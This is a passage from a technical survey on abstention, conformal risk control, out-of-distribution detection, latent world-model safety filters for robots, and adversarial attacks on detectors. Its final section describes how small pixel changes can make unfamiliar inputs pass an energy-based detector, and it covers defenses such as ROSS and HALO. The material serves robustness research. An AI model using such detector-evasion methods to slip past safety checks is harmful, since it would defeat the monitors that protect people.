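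One can also skip the probabilities and look for a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a target. If a threshold accepts $n$ labeled examples and $k$ of them are errors, the upper bound $b$ on the true selective risk solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance that the bound is wrong. With no errors, 59 accepted examples are enough to establish a risk below 5% with 95% confidence. A risk below 1% takes 299.

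Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the most lenient threshold whose bound meets the target. Because the search tries several thresholds, they divide $\delta$ among them. With about 5,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, $\delta$ at 0.1% and a target of 1%, the network answered on 78.6% of test images, with an error rate of 0.92%. Its error rate was about 6.5% when it answered on all of them.

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it also holds for a raw energy. The guarantee holds even if the score ranks images poorly, but coverage falls, sometimes to zero. Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size and divided a 5% chance of failure among them. Under that division, a threshold must accept at least 171 calibration images without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5%. With 250 calibration images, no threshold on the feature distance could meet the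 target. With 1,000, a threshold on softmax entropy let the model answer 84.8% of test images with an error rate of 2.05%, far below the target because the bound is conservative.

Certifying several groups separately takes much more data than certifying one. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answered examples a system needs for an 80% chance of certifying a 10% error limit when the true error rate is 5%. One group needs 179. Fifty groups, such as fifty tools that a software agent can call, need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407, because distinguishing 9% from 10% takes more data.

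*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the conformal rank argument from error rates to other bounded losses. The method requires that no input's loss increase as the threshold gets stricter. Selective risk doesn't meet this requirement, since its denominator changes with the threshold, but the loss "answered and wrong" does. With 999 calibration inputs and a 5% limit, the engineer picks the most lenient threshold that allows at most 49 wrong answers, because $(49+1)/1000$ is 5%. The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all inputs, so if the system answers only 60% of inputs, up to 8.3% of its answers may be wrong. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains, the bound also holds only on average over calibration sets, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's holds for most individual sets.

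*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) suggests using the method with a loss that penalizes both errors and abstentions. Such a loss violates the requirement, because it rises when a stricter threshold replaces a correct answer with an abstention. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two known fixes. One replaces each input's loss with the highest loss it would have at any stricter threshold. The other applies a similar correction to the average loss, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

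The first repair is useless in this case. If abstaining has a loss of 0.2, every correctly answered input gets a corrected loss of 0.2, so the method can never certify an average loss below that of a system that always abstains. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead gives guarantees that depend on how much the chosen parameters change when one data point is left out.

### Errors on familiar inputs and unfamiliar inputs

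A system may need to abstain because a familiar input is hard to classify or because an input is unfamiliar. Research on OOD detection usually tests only the second case. Xia and Bouganis (2022) criticize this in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, because rejecting a familiar input does no harm if the classifier would have mislabeled it. Using classifiers trained on 200 ImageNet classes, they tested how well scores separate correctly classified inputs from misclassified familiar inputs and from unfamiliar inputs.

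Heng and Soh (2025) studied errors under covariate shift in *Know When to Abstain*, for example from photographs to sketches of the same classes. They average the selective risk over all coverages and rescale the result so that a perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The table compares the two scores in both studies. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and EVA is an ordinary supervised classifier.

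| Test | Measure | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, own errors | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.904 | 0.821 |
| ResNet-50, unfamiliar images | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| CLIP, errors | Rescaled risk (lower is better) | 0.387 | 1.15 |
| EVA, errors | Rescaled risk (lower is better) | 0.264 | 0.573 |
| Shifted product reviews, errors | Rescaled risk (lower is better) | 0.401 | 0.428 |

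The energy score was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images and much worse at detecting the classifier's own errors. With CLIP, it did worse than a random order. Xia and Bouganis found that its advantage in ordinary OOD tests came from scoring misclassified familiar images more like correctly classified ones. That helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but it is a drawback for a system that has to avoid wrong answers.

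Heng and Soh's results also suggest why. The gap between the two largest logits scored 0.200 with CLIP, better than confidence. Unlike the energy, neither the gap nor the confidence depends on the overall level of the logits. That level seems to add mostly noise when judging whether the label is right.

The best score for CLIP, at 0.163, combined the logit gap with a comparison of two distances, one to training images the classifier got right and one to images it got wrong. This score needs labeled data, but 0.1% of ImageNet's labeled images were enough for it to match the logit gap alone on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

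### The best combined rule

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a system that faces both problems. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of rejecting a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of answering an unfamiliar one, and $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of an error on a familiar input. The system should abstain when

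$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Big(1-\max_yp(y\mid x)\Big)+c_{\text{out}}\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The left side is the expected loss from answering and the right side is the loss from abstaining, both divided by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Setting $c_{\text{out}}$ to zero gives Chow's rule.

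With $c_{\text{in}}=0.05$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.25$, an error on a familiar input has a weight of 0.70. If the classifier has a 10% chance of error, the first term is 0.07 and the system abstains however familiar the input is. If the chance of error is 2%, the first term is 0.014 and the system abstains only if the density ratio exceeds 0.144.

If training has made an energy follow the density of familiar inputs, the energy gives the $p_{\text{in}}$ in this ratio up to the partition function $Z$, but it contains no information about $p_{\text{out}}$. If we assume that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly, the ratio is proportional to $e^{E(x)}$. The unknown constant still matters because the rule adds the ratio to an error probability, so an error in $\log Z$ can reverse the decision.

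Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive a rule of the same form and prove that no algorithm can learn it from familiar data alone without assumptions about the distributions. Both groups therefore use unlabeled inputs recorded during deployment. They train a model to distinguish these from familiar inputs, then correct for the familiar inputs among them. If 90% of the recorded inputs are familiar and the density of all recorded inputs at $x$ is 1.4 times that of familiar data, the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is $(1.4-0.9)/0.1=5$. An error of 0.1 in the estimate of 1.4 would change this ratio by 1, so the method needs accurate estimates when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

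Narasimhan and colleagues also replaced the ratio with existing OOD scores. On ImageNet, a score based on the part of the features outside their usual subspace did better than softmax confidence on five of eight sets of unfamiliar images, while a score based on the size of the features did worse on all eight. Both scores were used in the same form of rule, so the difference came from how good a proxy each was for the ratio.

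In their comparison of single scores, the energy score had a lower combined penalty than confidence on every set of unfamiliar images when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, but a higher one on seven of eight sets when ImageNet was. Half of all test inputs were unfamiliar, and answering one carried three times the penalty of misclassifying a familiar image. If unfamiliar inputs were rare, errors on familiar ones would count for much more, and the energy score is weak on those.

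### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) includes the share $\pi$ of unfamiliar inputs in the rule by multiplying the density ratio by $\pi/(1-\pi)$. Suppose any wrong answer has a loss of 1, rejecting a familiar input has a loss of 0.04, and the classifier has a 1% chance of error. The system should then abstain when the density ratio exceeds 0.27 if 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, or 30 if 0.1% are.

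The same effect determines how many alarms are correct. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the energy score on average accepted 95% of familiar inputs and caught 67% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose a detector with these rates receives 10,000 inputs, of which 10 are unfamiliar.

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,990 | 499.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 6.7 |
| Total | 10,000 | 506.2 |

About 7 of the 506 alarms, or 1.3%, are correct. Catching all ten unfamiliar inputs would raise this only to 2%, because almost all the alarms come from the 5% of familiar inputs that fall above the threshold.

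Reviewing every alarm is still worthwhile if answering an unfamiliar input is more than about 76 times as bad as having to do one review. Some of the 499 familiar inputs may also be ones the classifier would have mislabeled. A classifier with a 5% error rate mislabels about 500 of the 10,000 inputs, fifty times the number of unfamiliar ones. In this setting, a score that detects the classifier's errors is likely to prevent more wrong answers than a better OOD detector.

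### Problems with how researchers measure abstention

The area under the risk-coverage curve, a common summary, mixes the quality of the abstention score with the accuracy of the classifier. A very accurate classifier gets a low area even if it abstains at random. This is why Heng and Soh also report the rescaled version. On tests that cover all thousand ImageNet classes, their best combinations had areas of 0.039 for EVA and 0.064 for CLIP, while the rescaled figures were closer, at 0.157 and 0.187. (The paper's text compares EVA with CLIP's average over a different group of tests, which makes CLIP look better.)

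A measure based only on how many correct answers a system keeps has the opposite flaw. Xia and Bouganis give the example of a classifier that gets only one input right. If that input has the highest confidence, their risk-recall measure takes its best possible value, so they use the measure only to compare scores for the same classifier.

Both measures also average over many thresholds, whereas a deployed system uses one. Xia and Bouganis therefore report the risk at the threshold that keeps 95% of correct answers. They also found that the best score depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs and the relative penalty for accepting them. An engineer can choose the penalty but rarely knows the share, so a result from an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence of how a score will perform when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

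### Abstention under distribution shift

The guarantees above assume that the labeled examples and the new inputs come from the same distribution. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee under arbitrary distribution shift requires either assumptions about the structure of the shift or a system that is allowed to abstain.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) measured how often abstention rules for language-model decision systems exceeded a 10% risk target. It tested two models in nine shifted environments with three training runs each, giving 27 tests per model. A rule based on the model's uncertainty exceeded the target in 5 tests with the first model and 3 with the second. A 90% guarantee would allow about three on average. The paper's own monitor exceeded the target in 4 tests with the first model and 6 with the second. Conformal prediction sets exceeded it in 14 and 9, and with the first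 model 24.5% of their answers were wrong. These sets control how often the correct answer is included across all inputs, not the error rate among the inputs a system chooses to answer.

Priye and colleagues show that the possible repairs depend on what has changed. They studied classifiers that sort user requests by intent, with a target of 90% correct answers. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, only 75.3% of answers were correct with an old threshold. Reweighting the calibration data by the exact change in frequencies raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

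Reweighting could not help when the requests looked the same but their correct labels had changed. Recalibrating on fresh labels corrected for a 5% shift by roughly halving coverage, and at 10% the recalibrated system abstained on every request. Monitoring was also slow to detect such changes, and with 2,000 labeled checks it detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time.

Missing information can cause a similar failure. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) removed two-thirds of the frames from videos before asking Google's Gemini model about them. More confident answers were still more often right, but the model's confidence changed only modestly, too little to reflect the lost evidence. The paper recommends limits that depend on the available evidence, which a system can check directly, for instance by counting the frames it received.

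## Safety filters on latent world models

A classifier that abstains can hand the case to a person, but a moving robot usually has no time to wait for one. It can instead use a safety filter, a program that scores each action the planner proposes before the robot carries it out. If the score is bad enough, the filter blocks the action and a backup policy takes over, for instance by braking.

When a robot relies on cameras, the safety filter often works from the latents of a world model. The world model has an encoder that turns observations into latents and a predictor that estimates the next latent from the current one and an action. It can be a JEPA, but many published filters use Dreamer, a family of world models that also learn to reconstruct the images.

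The filter has to look beyond the next step, because a car can still be on the road but too fast to stop before a wall. A common solution is a value function. A classifier trained on labeled examples gives each latent $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the latent shows a failure. The value is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

$$V(z)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\}$$

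Here $z'$ is the latent that the world model predicts after action $a$. If the margins along the safest course are 2, 0.5 and 1, the value is 0.5. The filter accepts the planner's action if the value of $z'$ is above a small threshold. Otherwise the backup policy takes the action with the highest value.

The filter learns these values from imagined futures, so it inherits the world model's errors. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that never entered a certain forbidden region in the training data. When the imagined car drove into that region, the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe place a moment later.

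### UNISafe and ensemble disagreement

The filter of Seo and colleagues, UNISafe, treats a lack of knowledge as a kind of failure. It trains an ensemble of $K$ predictors, each of which takes a latent and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution $p_k$ over the next latent. Their disagreement is

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k)$$

where $H$ is a form of entropy. If two predictors output the same distribution, $u$ is 0, however wide that distribution is. If their distributions don't overlap at all and are equally wide, $u$ is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The measure therefore aims at epistemic uncertainty. At the familiar junction described earlier, where half the cars turn left and half turn right, prediction error is always high, but predictors that have all learned this variation would agree.

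UNISafe replaces the margin with the smaller of $\ell(z)$ and $\kappa(\epsilon-u)$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Any step whose disagreement $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$ then counts as a failure, and the backup policy learns to avoid it. Because the value is a minimum over time, one uncertain step makes a whole trajectory look unsafe.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold $\epsilon$ using whole trajectories, since successive steps are not exchangeable. With both error rates set to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of the steps in a new in-distribution trajectory fall below the threshold. Like other bounds calibrated on in-distribution data, this guarantee limits only false alarms, so it does not support Seo and colleagues' conclusion that steps above the threshold can be "reliably classified as OOD".

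In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with a measure that includes noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but overrode the policy 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the filter based only on labeled failures. Including ordinary noise in the uncertainty measure reduced failures slightly more but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. In Jenga tests on a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe also prevented more collapses than the labeled-failures filter.

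In a simulated driving task, the calibrated filter identified 95% of unsafe states, but raising the threshold $\epsilon$ by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

The members of an ensemble learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch to a simulated driving task, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The positions and steering commands were like those in training, so ensemble disagreement was no higher inside the patch than outside it, and UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle.

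Disagreement can also fade during a long imagined future. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) tested Dreamer-type models on four simulated control tasks over 50 imagined steps without new observations. When the imagined future started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement among five predictors was high at first but soon fell to the level seen for familiar states, even though the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The imagined futures had drifted back to familiar parts of the latent space, much like the car that jumped out of the forbidden region. The models also systematically overestimated rewards.

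UNISafe has some protection against this drift because its value function retains the first uncertain step. But the protection fails if small errors add up without any single step crossing the threshold. Berger and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from the way Dreamer-type models learn their latents, and they did not test JEPAs.

### Assuming the worst within the observed error

Cao and Bansal's own filter uses the latent prediction error. This error arrives too late to judge the action that caused it, so the filter uses it to judge the next one. It draws a ball around the next predicted latent, $\hat z_{t+1}$, with a radius $q$ based on recent errors, and scores the action by the lowest value inside:

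$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q}V(z)$$

Suppose the predicted latent has a value of 0.5, the value falls by 2 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the filter requires at least 0.15. With a radius of 0.1, the lowest value is 0.3, so the filter accepts the action. If recent errors have increased the radius to 0.3, the lowest value is −0.1, so the backup takes over.

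Adaptive conformal inference, the method of Gibbs and Candès, adjusts the radius $q$ after each step. A cap on $q$ keeps the ball from covering latents that don't correspond to anything real. The filter starts with $q$ at the cap because it has no error measurements yet. On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply, the ball grew, and the backup policy steered the car away from the obstacle.

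Cao and Bansal prove a loose bound on how often the actual latent falls outside the ball. With their simulation settings, there is a 95% chance that this happens in at most a fraction $0.3+17/T$ of $T$ steps, which is 47% for 100 steps and approaches 30% as $T$ grows. The proof also assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, which no longer holds if the world suddenly changes. Even a tight bound would apply to distances between latents, not to failures, and they state that the filter has no formal safety guarantee.

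The evidence for the filter is therefore mainly experimental. In a simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures when they left the model and its inputs unchanged. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its camera images, UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it flagged so many states that the arm often stalled.

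They also made 480 runs with a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a trash can. They replayed action sequences that had previously succeeded or failed and checked whether each filter changed the outcome. UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many failures when the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly. When images were delayed, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. Searching for the lowest value raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

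### Calibrating on unsafe actions

Neither filter has a bound on the share of unsafe actions it accepts, which would require examples of unsafe actions. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) collected 50 such examples by having a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle of rice until it spilled. For each spill, they recorded the failure probability that the world model had predicted.

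The conformal rule then works as it does for false alarms, but is calibrated on the unsafe cases. For a tolerated miss rate of 12%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities. If a new spill is exchangeable with the old ones, it has at most a 6 in 51 chance of scoring below the threshold. A 2% miss rate would require at least 49 unsafe examples, and a 0.1% rate at least 999. Collecting that many examples is feasible for spilled rice but not for car crashes.

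Kim and colleagues compared a world model that used only a color camera with one that also used a touch sensor in the gripper. The camera could not show whether the bottle was full, so the camera-only model gave many real spills a low probability. Its filter therefore needed a threshold of 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the model with touch. Both filters let the robot spill in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle, close to the 12% target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%.

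People can also supply the unsafe examples by watching a robot and stopping it when it is in danger. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses these interruptions to build a warning system that detects unsafe states at a guaranteed rate and switches the robot to a backup mode.

Calibration thus fixes the miss rate, and the cost of missing information appears as refusals of safe actions.

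### States that share a latent

A filter computes its decision $r(z,u)$ from the latent $z$ and the proposed action $u$. If two states have the same latent, the filter must give the same decision for the same action in both. When that action is safe in one state and hazardous in the other, the decision is wrong in at least one of them. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that this holds for every filter that works from the latent, including value functions and monitors of model error. A better classifier or threshold can only change which mistake the filter makes.

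A different encoder can help if the missing information is in the observation. But if two states produce identical observations, every encoder gives them the same latent. For example, the camera images did not show whether Kim and colleagues' bottle was full, so no encoder could extract that information from them.

Keeping a record of past latents doesn't always help either. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, simulated a cart balancing a pole on a short track, with an encoder that kept only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Two runs had identical latents throughout, but one cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 9. The pole's motion didn't depend on the cart's position or speed, so the latent model made no prediction errors, and a filter based on prediction error, such as Cao and Bansal's, would not have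 detected either failure.

A safety filter can use a fixed margin to allow for information missing from the latent if the missing quantity shrinks on its own or can reduce safety only by a limited amount. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues prove that no such margin exists for a system in which the missing quantity leaves no trace in the latent, grows on its own and reduces safety without limit.

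### Measuring how much a filter must refuse

Latents are continuous, so two recorded states almost never have exactly the same latent. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore group similar latents and actions into cells. They define the **overlap** as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

Suppose the data contain 100 safe transitions and 10 hazards in three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
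|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

The overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazards must refuse B and C, including the 50 safe transitions they contain. The same argument proves the general case. The filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, so the share of safe transitions it refuses is at least the overlap. Refusing only those cells achieves this minimum.

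The minimum applies only to filters that make one decision per cell and miss no hazards in the data. If the filter in the example were allowed to miss one hazard in ten, it could accept cell B and refuse only 20 safe transitions. The overlap also depends on cell size, and would be zero for any encoder if every transition had its own cell. The overlap is useful for comparing latents at the same cell size, but not for predicting how often a trained filter will refuse.

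### What JEPA training can discard

The usual JEPA objective rewards latents that are predictable and varied, even if they lack information a controller needs. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that the encoder can discard every unstable part of a system and still minimize both the prediction loss and SIGReg, the penalty that pushes latents toward a Gaussian.

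Suppose a system has two quantities, one that doubles at every step and one that halves, and each action adds the same amount to both. An encoder that keeps only the halving quantity can predict its next latent perfectly. If that quantity is Gaussian, rescaling it also satisfies SIGReg. But an error of 0.01 in the doubling quantity grows to about 10 in ten steps without affecting the latent, so no controller that relies on this latent can correct it.

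To address this, Toso and colleagues train an extra network to reconstruct a whole sequence of actions from only the first and last latents. In the example, the halving quantity is enough to recover one action but not two, because its final value gives one equation with two unknowns. Keeping both quantities gives the second equation. Toso and colleagues prove that, for linear systems and sufficiently varied actions, exact reconstruction forces the encoder to keep every direction the actions can reach within the sequence. In practice, the reconstruction is only approximate.

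They tested the remedy on a simulated cart and pole with a linear controller derived from the learned model. The controller balanced the pole in all ten trials with action reconstruction and in none with SIGReg. But a planner that searched through many possible action sequences succeeded in all ten trials with either model, so the SIGReg model had retained some information about the pole. In a harder task with a walking robot, a similar planner moved the robot 9.15 meters on average with action reconstruction and less than 0.7 meters with SIGReg.

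Action reconstruction preserves what the robot's actions can change. It gives the encoder little reason to keep a fixed obstacle.

### The maze test

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian tested this kind of obstacle using Toso and colleagues' world model, trained with action reconstruction. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze that has a block at a random place in each episode. The block is visible in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and velocity. Each action consists of five pushes, and if the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches the block or a wall during the pushes or the braking afterwards.

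The researchers compared three ways to use the safety labels. The first filter was a classifier on the planner's unchanged latent. For the second, they added a safety prediction loss to the world model's training, so the planner's encoder also learned from the labels. The third had its own encoder, trained only on safety labels, next to an unchanged world model. They calibrated each filter to accept at most 2% of hazards, using one hazard from each of 598 episodes.

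| Latent | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error, but the one using the planner's latent accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The conformal bound covers hazards on average. Most hazards were collisions with walls, so the many misses among the rarer block hazards hardly affected the total.

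A direct test confirmed that the planner's latent did not represent the block. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent never distinguished the two scenes, refusing the action in both for 484 pairs and accepting it in both for 116. The filter with the separate encoder was correct on both scenes in 86% of pairs, and the filter on the jointly trained latent was correct on both in 10%.

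The refusal rates depend on how well the classifier uses each latent as well as on what the latent contains. The same small classifier, trained on the full state, including the block's exact position, refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than with the safety encoder. The full state contains everything relevant, so the classifier must have failed to use some of it. The safety encoder's advantage also depends on the target miss rate. It was larger at stricter targets and disappeared at 20%, where all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions.

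The researchers then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. They counted goals only in the 109 episodes where the block did not cut the ball off from its goal.

| Filter | Goals reached | Ended in wall contact | Ended in block contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model trained with labels | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

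The safety encoder prevented most contacts without reducing the number of goals reached. It allowed more contacts in total than the other two filters, which often stopped the ball before it could reach anything. For this test, its filter also used a different classifier, trained together with the encoder, that rejected 19.4% of safe actions in the recorded data.

### Other ways to add safety information

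Adding labels to the world model's training changed little in the maze, but related methods have worked elsewhere. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues trained small encoders for the cart and pole with an extra loss for recovering the cart's position. The loss cut the typical error in the recovered position from 14 centimeters to 0.6. With it, 29 of 30 encoders left room for a filter after accounting for the estimated safety margins, compared with none of 29 without it. The size of the latent model's error did not predict which encoders would leave room. These encoders received the true state instead of images, so their task was much easier than the one in the maze.

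Kim and colleagues used extra sensors during training only. A robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. With a safety filter trained on color images, it failed to do so in 17 of 20 trials. They then trained the world model to reconstruct thermal images as well, still with only color images as input. With the new filter, the robot lifted the pan every time, but often earlier than necessary, because the current temperature was still hard to infer from color images.

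A separate safety encoder is the best-supported choice in the maze, but that result comes from one simulated environment and one world model, with a single training run for each of the two planner latents. The calibration hazards came from random actions, so the 2% bound applies only to new hazards of the same kind. A planner chooses its actions and may favor those whose danger the model underestimates. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave extending the bound to planned actions for future work.

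## Adversarial inputs and planners that search for low energy

An attacker can alter an input until its energy is low, and a planner compares many possible actions and keeps those with the lowest energy. Both searches tend to end at inputs where the model mistakenly assigns low energy, so a detector with a low error rate on ordinary inputs, which are not selected for their energy, may fail on these.

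### Fooling a detector with small changes

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) describes two attacks on an OOD detector. One makes an unfamiliar image look familiar, so that a car might fail to slow down in fog. The other makes a familiar image look unfamiliar, which causes a false alarm. Tests often give the attacker full access to the network and allow changes to each pixel value of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, which leaves the subject of the picture unchanged.

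Such small changes can work because an image has so many values. In the example from Liu and colleagues, the energies of a CIFAR-10 image and a house number differed by about 4. A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 values, so if a slight change to each one lowers the energy by only 0.0013, changing them all lowers it by about 4. Some unfamiliar inputs need no alteration because they differ from familiar ones only in the null-space directions, which Isaac-Medina and colleagues showed do not affect the energy.

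Early defenses looked better than they were because researchers tested them with weak attacks. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two published defenses with attacks better suited to those defenses. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) found that almost all earlier methods did worse than guessing when the attacker could change pixel values by eight levels. Some of the original tests had attacked the classifier's label instead of the detector's score, and others had allowed changes of only one level.

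Standard detectors are still vulnerable to adversarial inputs. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked the energy score of CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested a defense called ROSS. The table gives AUROC values averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images.

| Largest change | Energy score, familiar images altered | Energy score, unfamiliar images altered | With ROSS, familiar images altered | With ROSS, unfamiliar images altered |
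|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.780 | 0.806 |
| 4 levels | 0.512 | 0.229 | 0.715 | 0.700 |
| 8 levels | 0.208 | 0.032 | 0.570 | 0.512 |

An AUROC of 0.032 means that altered unfamiliar images almost always score as more familiar than real familiar ones. Reversing the score would not help, because it would then rank unaltered images in the wrong order.

ROSS scores 25 noisy copies of each image and takes the median. If the median indicates a familiar image, ROSS treats the image as more familiar still when its scores vary little between copies, since the scores of unfamiliar images tend to be less stable. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same difference in stability, but replaces each image's score with the least familiar score it can find among slightly altered versions of the image. In tests by Stoica and colleagues,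 this second method protected mainly against the attack that alters familiar images. With an entropy-based score and changes of eight levels, the AUROC was 0.56 when they altered familiar images and 0.11 when they altered unfamiliar ones.

Even with ROSS, more than 90% of unfamiliar images passed the 95% threshold under attacks of eight levels. Adding more noise gives more protection but worsens detection when there is no attack. For the entropy-based score, raising the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 increased the AUROC on altered unfamiliar images from 0.189 to 0.543, but reduced it on unaltered images from 0.912 to 0.847. Stoica and colleagues call this sacrifice minimal, although the share of missed images rose from 32% to 46%. Their main attacks targeted the original score, not ROSS. In one setting they tried attacks aimed at ROSS and found them weaker, but a better attack could still make these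 results worse.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training simulates attacks while the network learns. HALO adds this to Outlier Exposure by penalizing any change in the classifier's outputs when a simulated attacker alters a familiar image or an outlier. In a two-dimensional example, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that altering only the familiar data in training did not protect the outliers, and vice versa.

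The table shows average AUROC for CIFAR-10 under attacks of eight levels. ATOM trains on altered outliers only. ATD, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed, trains a separate detector on altered outliers and altered in-distribution images.

| Method | No attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
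| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

HALO's results were almost the same when Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the energy score as the detector. Without an attack, its AUROC is about five points lower than Outlier Exposure's. It also doesn't extend well to harder data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.50 when both familiar and unfamiliar inputs were altered. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, and Meinke and colleagues found that two earlier versions required too much to be feasible at ImageNet resolution.

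Conformal calibration limits only false alarms on unaltered familiar inputs, so it does not solve the problem. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested this by moving the features of unfamiliar inputs toward those of familiar ones. When the features had moved a quarter of the way, the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 21.6%, while the false alarm rate fell from 5.8% to 4.9%. At three-quarters of the way, the detector caught only 0.4% of the altered inputs, though by then they were arguably mostly familiar.

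### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a given limit can alter the output by more than a stated amount. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) obtained certificates for a classifier's confidence near unfamiliar images, using interval bound propagation. This method computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit can take. If a unit computes $2a-b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1.

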